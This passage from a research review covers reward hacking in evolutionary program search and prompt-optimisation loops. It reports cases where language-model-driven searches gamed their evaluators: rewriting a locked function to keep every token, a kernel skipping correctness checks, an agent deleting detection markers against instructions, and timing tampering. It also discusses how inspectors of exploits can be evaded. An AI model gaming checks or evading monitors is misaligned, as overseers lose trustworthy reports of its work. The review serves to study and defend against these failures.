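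*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, distinguishes two kinds of episode. The "intuitive episode" is the natural unit that designers reward, such as one game or one conversation. The "incentivized episode" is the period over which training penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. In the prisoner's dilemma test, the intuitive episode is one move, but copying makes the incentivized episode longer because a member's previous move affects whether its policy survives.

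We can't tell from the experiments how often this happens in practice. Failures in the unit tests required large populations and short intervals between copies, whereas the populations in the previous sections mostly had between 8 and 80 members and trained for thousands or millions of steps between copies. But the number of steps is a poor basis for comparison, because an agent with a single adjustable number can change its whole policy much faster than a large network can. An interval that is long for the agent may be short for the network.

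Whether each member has its own environment probably matters more. If a company tests several recommenders on separate groups of users for weeks and keeps the one with the best final score, it is in effect running a copy step without context swapping, and each recommender benefits from the changes it caused in its own group.

Language models may have a related problem even without copying between models. A model trained to predict the next word normally gets no credit for making later words easier to predict. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) considers what could happen if such a model adopted functional decision theory, which encourages cooperation with similar agents, including future copies of oneself. The model might then do worse on the current example to make later ones more predictable, as in the unit tests. This is a hypothesis,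 and the copying experiments don't show that language models reason this way.

*MONA* (2025) uses myopia as a safeguard. It trains an agent on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much each action improves future prospects. The agent can learn plans that the overseer understands and approves of, but it isn't rewarded for strategies whose benefits come only later and in ways the overseer can't follow. If a designer trained a population this way and copied the agents with the best long-term results, selection could again favour those strategies. To avoid this, the copy step would need a score that leaves out the same delayed benefits.

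Another approach measures the shift in users' preferences instead of hiding the incentive. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) trains a user model on records of past behaviour to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would change users' preferences. The designer can then penalise changes outside a range considered safe, which could be based on how preferences would have developed without the recommender. In simulated experiments, the user model predicted preferences and responses to new recommenders well. Population-based training could include such a penalty in the score that decides which members are copied, but members could then score higher by exploiting errors in the user model.

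Someone also has to decide which changes are unwanted. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes an AI fitness trainer whose user, Diana, is tired and doesn't want to be nudged to exercise. Once she has exercised, she does want nudges, even for times when she is tired. The paper shows that this case can have the same mathematical structure as another in which influencing the person seems wrong. A rule based only on that structure would treat both cases alike, so whoever designs a penalty on influence has to make judgements using information that the formal description leaves out.

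## Program search by language models: when an exploit of the evaluator becomes a parent

In an evolutionary search over programs, the population consists of programs, and a language model mutates them. The recommenders in the previous section could raise their scores by changing their readers, but a program can sometimes raise its score more directly, by exploiting flaws in the code that scores it. That program may then become the parent of most later ones.

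### How the search works

Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are the best-known systems of this kind. OpenEvolve is an open-source engine that resembles AlphaEvolve. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, describe its loop:

1. The engine picks a parent from an archive of earlier programs, favouring high scores.
2. It shows a language model the parent's code and a few other programs from the archive.
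3. The model proposes an edit, and the engine applies it to a copy of the parent.
4. An automatic evaluator runs the new program on a small test and, if it does well enough, on a larger one.
5. The new program enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it beats the program already there, as in MAP-Elites.

Each new program is a copy of its parent with one edit, so it usually inherits any exploit in the parent's code. The exploit may also spread to other lineages, because the model's prompt includes high-scoring programs as examples and the model can copy code from them.

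### One exploit among twenty members

Suppose a population has 20 members, and in each round the bottom four each copy a random member of the top four. One member has found an exploit that always ranks it, and any copy of it, above every honest member. In the first round, the exploiter is one of four possible parents, so on average it is the parent of one of the four new copies. With two exploiters in the top four, an average of two new copies are exploiters. Once exploiters fill the top four, their number grows by four every round.

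| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiters, if copies always match the average share | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Exploiters, averaged over random runs | 1 | 2 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 18.0 |

The second row is lower because exploiters sometimes get fewer copies than their share early on. In 32% of runs, no other member copies the exploiter in the first round. Exploiters fill the whole population within six rounds in 57% of runs, within seven in 85% and within eight in 95%. They always fill it eventually, because the copy step never overwrites the top members.

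A member that ranks first by luck also gets one copy on average, but the copy doesn't inherit the luck. If all members are equally good, the expected size of the family formed by the member and its copy therefore stays at two, and the family has a one in ten chance of ever taking over the population.

### Selecting harder on a faulty score

A faulty score can do harm even without copying. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calculates an example exactly. A model can produce five outputs:

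| Output | Frequency | True reward | Faulty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The score is nearly right for the three common outputs and much too high for the two rare ones. Best-of-$n$ selection draws $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. It returns c if at least one draw is c and none is d or e, which has the probability

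$$0.96^n - 0.80^n$$

where 0.96 is the combined frequency of a, b and c, and 0.80 that of a and b. The same calculation for the other outputs gives these averages:

| Outputs drawn | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Eight draws usually include a c but rarely a d or an e, and true reward peaks there at 0.68. With 64 draws, the most likely winner is d, and with 1,024 the winner is almost always e. The score keeps rising as the number of draws grows, so a designer who sees only the score cannot tell that true reward is falling.

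Other faults in the score affect true reward differently. Wahi's second faulty score gives its highest mark to the most common output, which is worthless. Picking the higher-scoring of two draws then lowers true reward from 0.31 to 0.18. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain conditions true reward changes direction at most once as the number of draws $n$ grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their tuning method finds the best stopping point, but it needs examples with known true reward.

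In one-shot selection like this, the model that produces the outputs never changes, so the rare output has to appear again for each selection. With repeated copying, an exploit has to appear only once. If one mutation in 200 produces it, there is a 50% chance that it appears within 138 mutations, or about 35 rounds in the population of 20. It then takes over the population in about six more rounds.

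Experiments with coding agents also suggest that longer optimisation makes the problem worse. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* let agents improve programs using one set of tests and checked the results on another set hidden from the agents. The share of optimisations that improved the visible score without improving the hidden one was 26.4% after 10 steps and 57.8% after 100. These figures may include cases that aren't exploits, because luck and accidental fit to the visible tests can produce the same pattern.

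### A memory-saving rule that saved no memory

Poudel and colleagues used OpenEvolve to search for ways to save memory in language models. As a model reads a text, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in a cache, which becomes very large for long texts. An eviction policy decides which tokens to drop from the cache. Each population member was a short Python program that rated the tokens and returned a list of those to keep. The evaluator measured how well a model with the reduced cache did on RULER, a benchmark of long-text tasks.

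The evaluator didn't check how many tokens a program kept. In two of four runs, the best program was supposed to discard 88% of the cache and scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for the same model with its full cache. When Poudel and colleagues looked at the programs' token lists, they found that both programs kept every token. A mutation had deleted the code at the end of one line that cut the sorted list down to the permitted length.

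With the missing code restored, one program scored 68.2 and the other 27.0, a difference of 41 points that the exploit had hidden. The best standard method scored 70.6 on the same test. When a program keeps every token, its ratings no longer affect the score, so selection doesn't favor good ratings over bad ones, and mutations can ruin them without lowering the score. This may have happened to the program that scored 27.0, though its ratings may have been poor before the exploit appeared.

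In a later, longer run, Poudel and colleagues marked everything in the file except the rating formula as locked. After 1,073 iterations, the best program scored 90.7 while discarding 83% of the cache. This score was genuine, and close to the 91.2 of the rule they eventually published. At iteration 1,264, a program from another lineage scored 95.6 and became the new best. In this program, the language model had rewritten the locked function so that it again kept every token. The search did not retain the program that had scored 90.7.

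Only a comment in the file marked which code was off limits. OpenEvolve's standard prompt didn't tell the model about this restriction, and the engine applied edits anywhere in the file. Poudel and colleagues propose adding about ten lines of code to reject edits outside the permitted region, and one sentence to the prompt to explain the rule.

They also added output rules to the evaluator. A program that rates single tokens must now return exactly the permitted number of positions, all different and all within the text. The evaluator treats any violation as invalid output instead of giving the program a low score, so the program can't enter the archive.

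Such a rule can be applied without judging whether a program is cheating, but it has to allow for legitimate designs. Some eviction policies keep or drop whole blocks of tokens and can't always keep the exact number. For these policies, the evaluator accepts the length that the block selection produces. A program could still pass this looser rule by keeping every block, so Poudel and colleagues also propose a check for that.

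In this search, the exploit was easier to reach than a real improvement. Two of the four shorter runs found the exploit, which required deleting only a few characters. None of the four found the better family of rating formulas. The published rule came from another run, whose starting program the researchers had designed after studying earlier failures. Evolution raised that program's score by only about 0.2 points.

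### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

Kernels, which are programs that run on graphics processors, seem well suited to this kind of search because a computer can measure their speed and compare their output with a known answer. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to translate ordinary machine-learning code into kernels and then evolves faster versions. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted the company's claim of speed-ups as high as 10 to 100 times.

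Outside users couldn't reproduce the results, and one found that some kernels avoided the correctness check. Sakana AI confirmed this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), saying the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that in some cases let it skip the check. The company's chief executive said preliminary corrected results were closer to a gain of 10% to 100%, according to a Nikkei Asia report summarised in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

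The company later published a revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025). It includes examples of kernels that passed the checks of KernelBench, a public benchmark, with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. It also introduces a stricter benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions.

*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists several common exploits. Some programs call an existing library instead of providing a new kernel. Others contain a new kernel but never use it, and others do nothing and rely on the evaluator to read their output from reused memory.

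Stricter checks can find many such programs. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), checks during execution and code review by a language model together rejected 589 submissions from an agent, or 14.5% of the total. The most common exploit, in 6.4% of submissions, was to calculate with lower numerical precision than the task required. Another 3.3% tampered with the functions that measure time. A test that only checks whether outputs are within a tolerance of the right answers could miss both exploits.

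### Programs that disable a check and judges that read the wrong thing

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents that modify their own code. In one experiment, its designers wanted to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool, such as a test runner. Their software inserted special markers in the log whenever a tool ran. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool's output.

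*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes two agents from this search. One reached a score of 1.67 without cheating, after its lineage had improved the logging to detect false claims better. Another scored highly without solving the problem, because it had removed the markers that the detector looked for in the log, despite instructions not to change them. Such cheating was more frequent when the agents could see the code of the checking functions. Hiding that code therefore seems to help, but this agent disabled the check by changing the log that the check relied on.

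A learned judge can fail even if no member can touch its code. Rainbow Teaming is an evolutionary search for varied prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, so that developers can find and fix weaknesses. Its selection score was a classifier's estimate of the probability that an answer was unsafe. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts, Mikayel Samvelyan describes how the search found prompts that fooled the classifier into labelling safe answers as unsafe, and the archive filled up with prompts that didn't work.

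The team replaced the classifier with a judge that compares answers. Samvelyan says this judge was more resistant to the problem but gives no figures. This is possibly because an unusual prompt can push a classifier's output to an extreme value, while in a comparison a harmless answer has to look more unsafe than a truly unsafe one. Comparison also leaves no inflated score for later challengers to beat. It can't correct a preference that the judge applies in every comparison, such as a preference for longer answers.

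Dharna and colleagues also describe ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles to fill an archive with every combination of skills. A second language model labels the skills that each puzzle requires. When the archive started with only three puzzles, the generator wrote comments that described simple puzzles as needing advanced skills, and the labeller assigned those skills to the puzzles. The designers fixed this by giving the labeller only the solution's code, without the comments.

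### Barring flagged programs from becoming parents

Output rules only stop exploits the designer has thought of. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, add a more general check. In their system, Vesper, coding agents write programs and an evaluator scores them. A separate agent then reads each program and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs flagged as exploits can't become parents, whatever their score.

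In the 20-member example, barring the first exploiter would prevent the takeover. Vesper's settings would let an exploit spread quickly. It has five subpopulations of at most five programs each and draws 70% of parents from the top 20% by score. If it ranks programs within each subpopulation, the top 20% is one program, and a top-ranked exploit would be the parent of most new programs in that subpopulation.

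Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on the problem of placing 26 circles in a unit square without overlaps to maximize the sum of their radii. AlphaEvolve had reached a sum of 2.6358. The circles' total area can't exceed 1, so the sum must be less than 2.88. Without inspection, the stronger of two language models still produced programs that scored more than ten billion. The researchers removed all scores above 3 from the runs without inspection before reporting the best result.

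Each setting had two runs with the same token budget. In half of the settings, agents could look up earlier attempts in a database.

| Language model | Database | Inspection | Programs per run | Flagged | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | no | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
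| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | no | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | no | yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | no | no | 110 | – | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | yes | yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | yes | no | 90 | – | 2.63598 |

With inspection, the stronger model's best valid score was the same in one comparison and lower in the other three, although Ishibashi and colleagues write that inspection improved its results. Inspection also used up tokens, so the model produced about a quarter fewer programs.

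This is weak evidence against inspection, because inspection could do little to help on this problem. The stronger model reached AlphaEvolve's level after about a tenth of the token budget, possibly before exploits had displaced valid programs. Such displacement could do more harm on a problem that takes longer to solve. The cut-off at 3 might also have missed a modest exploit, such as letting the circles overlap slightly.

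Vesper's results suggest that stronger models exploit evaluators more often, though they cover only two models and one problem. The inspector used the same small model that had written the unflagged programs, so it may have missed that model's exploits. But the small model's scores never went above 3 even without inspection, so it doesn't seem to have used the extreme exploits that the stronger model found. By contrast, Poudel and colleagues recommend stronger models because they expect them to follow rules that the software doesn't enforce, but they didn't test this.

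Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how many of the inspector's flags were correct or how many exploits it missed. The inspector flagged none of the roughly 375 programs that the small model wrote under inspection, so false alarms must have been rare for those. They may be more common for the stronger model's programs, which could use more unusual methods.

Even a low rate of false alarms can matter. Suppose 5% of programs contain an exploit, and the inspector flags 90% of these but also 5% of the programs without one. About half of its flags are then wrong. If the inspector tends to flag unusual methods as exploits, it also steers the search towards conventional ones.

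### Exploits that the inspector misses

When an inspector decides which programs can become parents, selection also favors programs that pass the inspection. Suppose that of every 100 new programs, eight contain a crude exploit and two contain a subtle one. If the inspector catches 90% of the crude exploits and 20% of the subtle ones, then on average 0.8 crude and 1.6 subtle exploits get through. The subtle share of exploits rises from a fifth among all new programs to two-thirds among those that can become parents.

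Whether repeated inspection helps depends on why the inspector missed an exploit. If it missed the exploit by chance, inspecting the program and its descendants again will probably catch it. But if it missed the exploit because of how the code looks, the descendants will look much the same and probably pass too. The ability to pass is then heritable, like gaming in general, and repeating the same inspection would help as little as retesting did against gaming in the first section.

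Even an exploit that the inspector usually catches can spread if the inspector checks only new copies. In the population of 20, suppose one exploiter gets through, the inspector catches each later copy with 90% probability, and a failed copy leaves the old member in place. If copies get through at exactly the average rate, the number of exploiters still grows from one to 16 in about 45 rounds, compared with five rounds without inspection. Reinspecting every member every round would stop this if the inspector's misses are random.

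Inspecting only the final results has a similar weakness. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its kernels with Sakana AI's public archive of about 30,000. For each problem, a reviewer examined the archive's entries from fastest to slowest, rejecting any that cheated or contained no real kernel, until one passed. This is much better than taking the fastest entry unexamined. But if the ten fastest entries for a problem all cheated, and the reviewer caught each with 90% probability independently, the reviewer would accept one of them 65% of the time.

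None of these studies measured whether inspection makes the remaining exploits harder to detect over the course of a search. Some cases are consistent with that effect. Rainbow Teaming's search found weaknesses in the classifier that judged it. In the cache-eviction search, the same exploit came back through a function the researchers had marked as locked, though this happened in a single run and may have been chance.

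Self-criticism has also had mixed results. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tested asking an agent to review its own work, either at random or after a sudden jump in score. On KernelBench, this reduced the share of false improvements by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems, it did not consistently reduce the share, and in some settings the share rose. Because the agent is reviewing its own work, it may overlook the same things twice.

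Using several judges can make it harder to exploit any one judge's errors, but Wahi points out that the judges may share a weakness that repeated optimisation can expose. A designer could test for this with a second inspector whose verdicts never affect which programs become parents. If it finds more and more exploits among the programs the first inspector passed, the search is probably selecting for exploits that the first one misses.

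## Language models rewriting their own instructions: measured gains against real ones

Hu and Tang, of Meta and Microsoft, tested how much of the reported progress is real when a language model rewrites its own instructions. They used 600 test items that never affected selection, so scores on those items could reveal gains that were due to luck.

In these loops, the population members are short instructions that the model reads before every question it answers. The first might be "Classify the question." In each generation, the model writes several new versions, a program scores them on a small set of items, and the best one replaces the current version if it scores higher.

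The copy step copies only the instruction text, and the model's weights stay the same. Unlike a network in population-based training, an instruction doesn't learn between copy steps, so all progress has to come from choosing the right rewrites. Most of these loops also keep only one current version, so if the loop picks a bad rewrite, it has no other lineage to fall back on.

In Hu and Tang's loops, the model always gives its most probable answer and the program stores the result, so testing the same instruction again on the same items would add nothing. An instruction can still score well by luck if it happens to suit the items in the selection set. Most systems reuse that set in every generation, so rewrites that lead to the same answers get the same lucky score.

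### A model of one decision

If the current instruction gets 8 of 16 items right and a rewrite gets 10, the measured gain is 12.5 percentage points. Items that both get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the gain, so its random error depends on how many answers the rewrite changes. If the difference on a single item has a variance of 0.1, within the range Hu and Tang observed, the standard error of the gain is $\sqrt{0.1/16}$, or 7.9 points. With 256 items, it is 2 points.

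Their model splits this error into two parts. The first is shared by all rewrites, because each is compared with the same current instruction on the same items. If those items happen to suit the current instruction, every rewrite looks worse than it is. This doesn't change which rewrite ranks first, but it can decide whether that rewrite replaces the current version. The second part is separate for each rewrite and does affect the ranking.

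The proposal bias is the average true effect of the rewrites, and the proposal spread is the standard deviation of those effects. A negative bias means the typical rewrite does harm. In the model, effects and errors are normally distributed.

Proposition 1 gives the average amount by which the best-scoring rewrite's measured gain exceeds its true gain on a fresh set of items:

$$\text{overstatement} = (1-h_w^2)\,\sigma_w\,\kappa_K, \qquad \sigma_w^2 = s^2 + e_\eta^2, \qquad h_w^2 = \frac{s^2}{\sigma_w^2}$$

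Here $s$ is the proposal spread, $e_\eta$ is the standard deviation of the separate error, and $\kappa_K$ is the average of the highest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution (1.03 for four rewrites). The term $h_w^2$ corresponds to heritability in the breeder's equation. The shared error averages zero on fresh items, so it drops out.

Let half of the per-item variance of 0.1 come from separate errors, which is close to what Hu and Tang found. The separate error is then 5.6 points with 16 items and 1.4 with 256. With four rewrites, the formula gives these values, in points:

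| Spread of true effects | Items | Winner's measured lead over the average rewrite | Real lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 16 | 9.2 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 256 | 7.4 | 7.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 16 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 256 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

When the rewrites differ little, scores on 16 items mostly reflect luck. The measured lead falls only from 9.2 to 6.1 points, while the real lead almost disappears.

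### Reporting gains while getting worse

The formula covers the best-scoring rewrite whether or not it replaces the current version. If the loop accepts only rewrites that score higher, and most rewrites are harmful, the scores of accepted rewrites overstate the gain by more. For example, with 16 items, one standard error is 7.9 points, and a single rewrite that is truly 7.9 points worse than the current instruction still scores higher about 16% of the time. When it does, it appears 4.2 points better on average, so the measured gain is about 12 points too high.

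Proposition 3 applies this to a whole run in which all rewrites are equally harmful and the loop draws fresh items in every generation. Suppose each rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points, with the same errors as in the table. The loop replaces the current instruction whenever the best of four rewrites outscores it, and logs each replacement as a gain. With 16 items, this happens in 54% of generations, and accuracy falls by an average of 2.7 points per generation. With 256 items, it happens in about 2% of generations, and accuracy falls by an average of 0.1 points per generation.

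Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out a milder case, in which every proposal is exactly as good as the starting version and the loop stores its scores. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a loop that tests 99 proposals in turn accepts 4.2 of them on average. Its score rises by 2.5 standard deviations of the error, while true quality doesn't change. They offer this as a reference point, since real rewrites lead to correct answers on many of the same items, so their errors are correlated. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the loop would accept nothing.

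### The experiments

Hu and Tang used three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters both answered the items and rewrote the instruction. In each of 20 generations, it received the current instruction and four items it had got wrong, and wrote four new versions of the instruction.

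Some exploratory runs scored every rewrite on the 600 held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, and on TREC 75% to 100% of first rewrites did. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the task and model. On average, later rewrites lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points, so the negative proposal bias in Proposition 3 is realistic.

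For the main study, they recorded their hypotheses in a dated plan before the first run. They used 600 new held-out items and ran each combination of model, task and selection set eight times. The failures shown to the model came from a separate pool of items, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. These are the results for greedy acceptance, which accepts any rewrite that raises the score. The gap is the final selection score minus held-out accuracy.

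| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Gap, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Gap, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. This gap narrowed by a statistically significant amount in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77. On that task, the score in the loops with 16 items rose by an average of 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy ended slightly below that of the starting instruction.

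A larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, though it required 16 times as much evaluation. On GSM8K the difference was within the noise, and no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points. A more accurate score can't help much if the model rarely writes a better instruction.

Hu and Tang also hand-wrote a TREC instruction that simply defines all 50 question types. It raised the 7B model's accuracy by 17 points, close to the loop's gain after 20 generations with 256 items. The 1.5B model gained less than one point.

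One-sentence instructions are easy to improve, which could make these loops look better than they would be in practice. Hu and Tang therefore reran the loop with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent instruction. With 16 items, the average measured gain over eight runs on TREC was 14.8 points, while real accuracy fell by 1.5 points. On Banking77, the measured gain was 11.7 points and the real gain was 0.2. With 256 items, the measured gains were 6.0 points on TREC and 3.6 on Banking77, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang decided to add half of these runs after seeing the first half, so the significance tests are weaker evidence here.

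The study is a preprint and covers only instructions for small models on tasks with fixed right answers, not agents or code. The overstatement should be larger under Proposition 1 when a model's performance varies between attempts, because each rewrite's score then carries its own additional noise. The held-out items use the same marking rule as the selection items, so they can be used to detect gains that came from luck but not gains that came from gaming the rule.

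### A lucky current version raises the bar

Proposition 3 doesn't apply to most loops, because they reuse their selection items. In those loops, a rewrite has to beat the current version's lucky score, just as a challenger has to beat a champion's stored score. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism "lock-in".

Suppose the current instruction has a true accuracy of 50% but got 10 of the 16 items right. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 55% needs at least 11 to beat it, which happens 20% of the time if the random errors in the two scores are independent. If the current instruction had scored 8, matching its true accuracy, the rewrite would have beaten it 56% of the time.

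But a rewrite that keeps most of the wording may also keep most of the luck, and then the current version is no harder to beat than before. The strength of lock-in therefore depends on how much luck rewrites share with the current version, which the model can't determine for reused items.

Several observations fit lock-in. With 16 items, the current version's score was inflated by 7.6 points more than the starting instruction's in the first three generations, and by 13.6 points more in the last ten. Replacements of an already selected version overstated their gain by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 the model predicts for fresh items. On TREC, the eight 1.5B runs accepted 22 rewrites with 16 items and 46 with 256, and about the same share were harmful.

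Coarse scoring could also explain the last of these. A score on 16 items moves in steps of 6.25 points, so a slightly better rewrite often ties with the current version, and greedy acceptance rejects ties.

It's also unclear whether lock-in makes the loop miss any real improvements. In the exploratory runs where Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on the held-out items, 16% of rewrites in the last ten generations scored higher than the current version on those items, but only 1.7% did on the selection set. Most of the held-out gains were smaller than 1.8 points, about one standard error of the held-out measurement, so they may not be real. Hu and Tang therefore describe the pattern as consistent with lock-in and don't claim to have isolated it.

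In one setting, the loops drew new selection items in every generation, which removes the inherited luck. Over three runs, these loops accepted 33 rewrites, compared with 16 for loops that reused their items, and a larger share of the 33 were harmful. Their final real gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 for the loops that reused items. This resembles the LeadingOnes results of Antipov and Doerr, where a stored score that was too high protected the search from decline. Three runs are few, though, and the loops with new items also happened to produce fewer valid rewrites per generation.

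### Two prompt optimizers

GEPA, a widely used prompt optimizer, is closer to population-based training because it keeps a pool of versions. A language model uses failures on a few training items to write a new instruction. GEPA scores promising versions on the same validation set throughout the run and, at the end, returns the version with the highest score.

MIPROv2 writes a fixed set of instructions at the start and searches among them with Bayesian optimisation. Hu and Tang ran GEPA and MIPROv2 with Qwen3.5-4B answering and a 27-billion-parameter model writing the instructions. The table shows the average gain in points over the starting program across five runs. The GEPA runs stop after 1,000 metric calls, each scoring one answer.

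| Optimizer and task | Reported, 16 items | Real, 16 items | Reported, 256 items | Real, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 validation items, about half of GEPA's measured gain on TREC was real, and almost none of its measured gain on Banking77 was. These gains are calculated from the scores GEPA uses internally to choose a version of the instructions. The GEPA paper reports results on separate test sets, so the table doesn't cast doubt on its published gains.

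GEPA's real gain hardly depended on the size of the validation set, probably because a smaller set leaves more calls for search. Within 1,000 calls, GEPA wrote 38 to 45 new instructions per run with 16 validation items, but only 3 to 5 with 256. Choosing among many versions with noisier scores worked about as well as choosing among a few with accurate ones, much as extra generations made up for noisy rankings in Wang and Lu's tests.

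More search raised the reported gain. In longer runs of 2,250 calls with 16 items, GEPA's pool grew to 91 versions, and its reported gain on TREC was 45.0 points, while the real gain was 18.5. This overstatement of 26.5 points exceeds the 14.1 that Proposition 1 predicts with the pool size as the number of candidates. The formula assumes that earlier selection has not affected the candidates, but GEPA had already picked their parents partly on the same validation scores.

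MIPROv2 gives a cleaner test of selection noise because it chose among almost identical instructions with either validation set. On TREC, its real gain was 5.8 points with the smaller set and 11.4 with the larger one, and the larger set did better in all five runs. A small validation set can therefore lead to a worse instruction being chosen, as well as inflating that instruction's score.

### Stricter acceptance rules

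If greedy acceptance lets in so much luck, a stricter rule seems the obvious remedy. Hu and Tang tested three in complete runs:

- A McNemar test looks only at the items on which two instructions disagree. It accepts the rewrite if it wins so many of these that chance would produce the result less than 5% of the time.
- Select-then-confirm picks the best rewrite on one half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the current version on the other half.
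- A Bayes gate accepts a rewrite if its expected true gain is positive, given the proposal bias and spread in earlier pilot runs. With a bias of −5 points, a spread of 7 and independent errors, a rewrite has to measure at least 6.4 points better with 16 items, but only 0.4 points better with 256.

These are the real gains over whole runs with 16 items, in points:

| Rule | 1.5B, TREC | 7B, TREC | 1.5B, Banking77 | 1.5B, GSM8K |
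|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 13.7 | 14.0 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| McNemar | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Select-then-confirm | 15.8 | 7.6 | −2.3 | 1.1 |
| Bayes gate | 12.4 | 11.5 | 0.5 | −4.3 |

None of them beat greedy acceptance overall. The McNemar test accepted only three rewrites in 32 runs, so it avoided harmful rewrites but also missed nearly all the good ones. Averaged over the four settings, select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance, and the Bayes gate ended 2.1 points below it (95% interval from 4.3 points below to 0.1 points above).

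The gate had looked promising when Hu and Tang replayed single decisions with 16 fresh items each. Greedy acceptance lowered real accuracy by 0.47 points per decision, and the gate raised it by 0.28. In whole runs with reused items, lock-in may already have reduced the number of changes greedy acceptance let through, leaving fewer harmful ones for a stricter rule to block.

### Betting on a rewrite

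*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a rule that works like a series of bets. The program starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes half of its current wealth on each item where the current instruction and the rewrite disagree. If the rewrite is right, the wealth grows by half, and if it is wrong, the wealth halves. The program accepts the rewrite once the wealth reaches 20. If the rewrite is no better than the current instruction, the bets are fair at best, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. The program can therefore check the result after every item and stop early without raising the chance of accepting such a rewrite above 5%.

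ZayxShawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models, using 40 items to select instructions and 120 others to check the results. Where no large improvement was available, greedy acceptance replaced the instruction 13 to 21 times per run. At least 72% of these changes brought no real gain, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted almost no changes. In another test, the starting instruction contained a harmful sentence, and removing it brought a large gain. PACE accepted only that change, while 30% to 42% of the changes greedy acceptance made were useless or harmful. Both rules reached the same final accuracy with one model, and PACE's lead with the other was within the variation between runs.

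Those tests suit a strict rule because the best strategy was to accept one obvious improvement or nothing. But on TREC, the Qwen2.5 loops made about half of their progress after the first generation, and a rule that requires strong evidence can miss these later gains. PACE needs at least eight wins without a loss to accept a rewrite, since seven raise the wealth only to 17.1, and rewrites rarely achieve this with 16 items.

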